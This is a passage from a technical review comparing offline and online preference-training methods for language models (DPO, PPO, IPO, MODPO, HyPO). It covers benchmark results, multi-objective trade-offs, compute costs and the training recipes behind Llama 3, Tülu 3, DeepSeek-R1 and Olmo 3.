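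|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 92.0 | 92.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 67.3 | 79.4 |
| Anthropic's data | 57.8 | 57.9 | 93.4 | 92.8 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 93.3 | 92.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 91.9 | 91.8 |

PPO had a higher average score than DPO on every dataset, but by only 0.7 points overall. Its largest advantage was 2.9 points in programming, and it scored 2.5 points lower than DPO in truthfulness. Changing the dataset from Chatbot Arena to UltraFeedback raised DPO's average by 6.3 points, nine times the average gain from switching to PPO.

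Ivison and colleagues report that PPO scored 2.3 points higher than DPO on safety, averaged across five datasets. The gain came from Chatbot Arena, where DPO had made the model much less safe. On the other four datasets, PPO averaged 0.2 points lower than DPO. PPO may therefore limit the damage from bad comparisons, but these results don't show that it is safer in general.

UltraFeedback also allows a small test of separate objectives, because it gives each response an overall score and separate scores for several qualities. DPO averaged 60.3 when the overall score determined the preferred response in each pair and 61.0 when the average of the separate scores did. This 0.7-point gain on one dataset is about as large as PPO's average lead over DPO, and it required no reinforcement learning.

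A better reward model did not reliably produce a better policy. Training the 13-billion-parameter reward model on more datasets raised its score on a reward-model benchmark from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy's average score fell from 62.2 to 61.6. Enlarging the original reward model to 70 billion parameters raised the policy's average score only to 62.8, mostly because the policy did better at mathematics.

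PPO was also sensitive to its prompts. When Ivison and colleagues added more mathematics and programming prompts, the score of a policy based on Llama 3 fell from 65.8 to 58.9, while the score of the Llama 2 version fell by 0.4 points. They did not measure how much compute either algorithm used, so their results can't show whether PPO's small lead was worth the compute.

### Holding the loss fixed

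DPO and PPO differ in both their losses and the source of their responses. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) separated these two differences by using the same loss for offline and online training. That loss, IPO, is similar to DPO's but pushes the gap between two responses towards a fixed target instead of widening it without limit. Offline training took its response pairs from a dataset, while online training sampled them from the current policy and used a learned preference model to choose the winner.

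Tang and colleagues compared online and offline training separately on summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena votes. They used an 11-billion-parameter preference model instead of people to relabel the data and evaluate the final policies, which had 770 million parameters. Online training generally did better on all four tasks when the policies had equal KL divergence from the starting model. This result is more convincing because they tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training. But they did not compare the methods at equal compute.

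They then tested several explanations:

- **Coverage.** They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained offline on the result. This barely helped, except on Chatbot Arena, where it nearly closed the gap.
- **Quality.** They generated a dataset with the final online policy, which wrote much better responses. Offline training on it improved only slightly on the starting model.
- **Classification.** Offline policies became better at telling which stored response had won, reaching 60% to 70% accuracy. Online policies stayed below about 50% but wrote better responses.
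- **Size.** Larger policies did not remove the gap.

The shuffling experiment doesn't contradict Song and colleagues. It shows that having the right responses somewhere in the dataset may not be enough, because a comparison seems to be most useful while the policy is likely to generate those responses. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the data only had to be roughly up to date.

Chen and colleagues evaluated RACO, an offline method, partly by how strongly the policy favoured the winning summary in held-out pairs. Tang and colleagues found little connection between this ability and the quality of a policy's own writing, so RACO's results on newly written summaries are the better evidence.

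### What happens with several objectives

Tang and colleagues trained on one objective at a time. Song and colleagues' experiments also used a single preference label, and Xu and colleagues merged two labels before training. Ivison and colleagues averaged several scores for UltraFeedback but still trained on one preference. None of them compared offline and online training across a range of weightings.

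Multi-objective studies that compared offline and online training tend to favour offline training. MODPO matched or beat MORLHF in Zhou and colleagues' tests and clearly beat it in Gu and colleagues'. This is probably because the online baselines were weak. The researchers were proposing offline or mostly offline methods, and a third of the responses from Gu and colleagues' MORLHF baseline had collapsed. Xu and colleagues' programming results show how much PPO can lose through poor settings. It would be surprising if adding objectives reversed the advantage of online training, since stored data is then less likely to contain responses that are good for every objective.

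Tests of online DPO don't settle the question either. It did well against other online methods, both in the MOSLIM experiments and in its multi-objective form, MO-ODPO, but Gupta and colleagues did not compare MO-ODPO with a purely offline method. A convincing test would compare a well-tuned online method with MODPO, using the same labels and starting model, and have people judge the responses at several weightings of the objectives.

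### Repeated rounds of offline training

A developer can keep an offline loss and still collect new data between rounds of training. The steps are the same as in MO-ODPO, except that the policy writes a whole round of responses before DPO training begins, and the trained policy then writes the next round. People or programs can replace the reward models as judges of the responses.

This separates generating responses from training, so a developer can use fast serving software and inspect the responses before the next update. It still needs rollouts and a way to judge them. Tang and colleagues' result with light shuffling suggests that slightly old responses are acceptable. They also found that offline training improved when the data came from a policy close to the starting one.

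Xu and colleagues tested four rounds of DPO on the safety data, using a learned reward model to label the pairs. The share of safe responses rose from 86.7% after one round to 99.7% after two, but helpfulness stayed at about −3, far below PPO's 1.69. On Anthropic's data, repeated rounds closed about 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO, as scored by a separate reward model, and GPT-4 preferred PPO's responses in only 36% of comparisons, against 28% for repeated DPO.

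Results on programming were again poor. Repeated DPO solved 3.2% of the hard problems, fewer than the model had solved before training. One possible reason is that, at least in the setup for the easier problems, the researchers used a solution from the dataset as the preferred response when the model wrote no correct program. Training on the hardest problems therefore still relied on text that the policy would not have written.

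Song and colleagues propose a smaller change, called HyPO. It applies the DPO loss to stored comparisons and estimates the KL penalty from new responses, which need no labels or reward model. HyPO beat DPO on Reddit summaries and general chat, and it stayed closer to the reference model on the summaries. Song and colleagues say HyPO keeps DPO's computational and memory efficiency. This is fair for memory, but HyPO has to generate text during training, which is slow.

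### What developers have chosen

Published recipes used to rely on one method but now use different methods for different signals. OpenAI used PPO for InstructGPT, and Meta used it for Llama 2-Chat before switching to DPO for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that PPO needed more compute than DPO for large models and performed worse, especially at following instructions. Meta did this training in six rounds, mainly on recent responses from its best models, so its results don't show how well DPO works on old data.

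The Allen Institute for AI used DPO first and online reinforcement learning afterwards in both Tülu 3 (2024) and Olmo 3 (2025). DeepSeek used online training for preferences as well as reasoning in DeepSeek-R1 (2025).

| Model | Preference training | Online reinforcement learning | Source of the signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | DPO in six rounds | None in the final recipe | Human comparisons, plus a learned reward model to select responses for fine-tuning |
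| Tülu 3 | DPO on responses from itself and other models | PPO on mathematics and precise instructions | GPT-4o ratings of four qualities for DPO, programs for PPO |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Part of the online stage | GRPO | Rules for reasoning, learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness |
| Olmo 3 | DPO mainly on other models' responses | A version of GRPO | Programs where answers can be checked, a judge model for general chat |

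DeepSeek-R1 is the clearest case of multi-objective RLHF in the table. Its helpfulness reward was based only on the final answer, while its harmlessness reward was based on both the reasoning and the answer. Tülu 3 also had several objectives, but it averaged GPT-4o's ratings across those objectives before training, so DPO received one preference for each pair of responses.

These reports show what worked for each developer, but they are weaker evidence about which algorithm is best because the models also differ in size and data. Less is public about the leading closed models. Wang and colleagues describe GPT-4, Claude and Gemini as products of RLHF, but that description doesn't specify how many reward models the developers used or how they weighted them.

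### Which method suits which task

The number of trade-offs needed has the largest effect on compute. In Zhou and colleagues' work, one MORLHF run took as much compute as about three and a half MODPO runs, so offline training uses less compute for one or two trade-offs. For more than about four, a single online run with the weights in the prompt could use less compute than separate MODPO runs. If the online run has to train twice as long, that threshold rises to about seven. RiC also covers every trade-off with one model, and most of its training is offline.

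Online training is more worthwhile when responses can be checked reliably. A program that tests code can score responses unlike any in the dataset, whereas a learned reward model becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from the data the reward model was trained on. For tone or general helpfulness, PPO's measured lead over DPO is often small, so a developer may gain more by collecting better comparisons than by training online. A developer with both kinds of objective can use DPO for qualities that need human judgement and online training for those that a program can check.

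The age of the data matters because the policy's responses can become unlike the ones that were compared. Offline training is safest with comparisons between the current model's responses, and riskiest when it repeats for several rounds on the same old pairs. Responses from other models can still work well, as UltraFeedback shows, so old data is worth testing rather than discarding. The best test is to sample new responses from the trained policy and have people judge them on each objective. If performance on one objective has dropped, trying another round with fresh comparisons takes fewer resources than switching fully to PPO.

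Expensive rollouts favour offline training, but the tasks that require them are often ones that fixed data covers poorly. An agent that edits a film may call tools dozens of times, and each choice affects what it sees next. If it has a 2% chance of departing from the stored examples at each step, it has only a 36% chance of completing 50 steps without leaving them. For such tasks, a developer could train offline first and reserve online training for the parts where the agent most often goes wrong.
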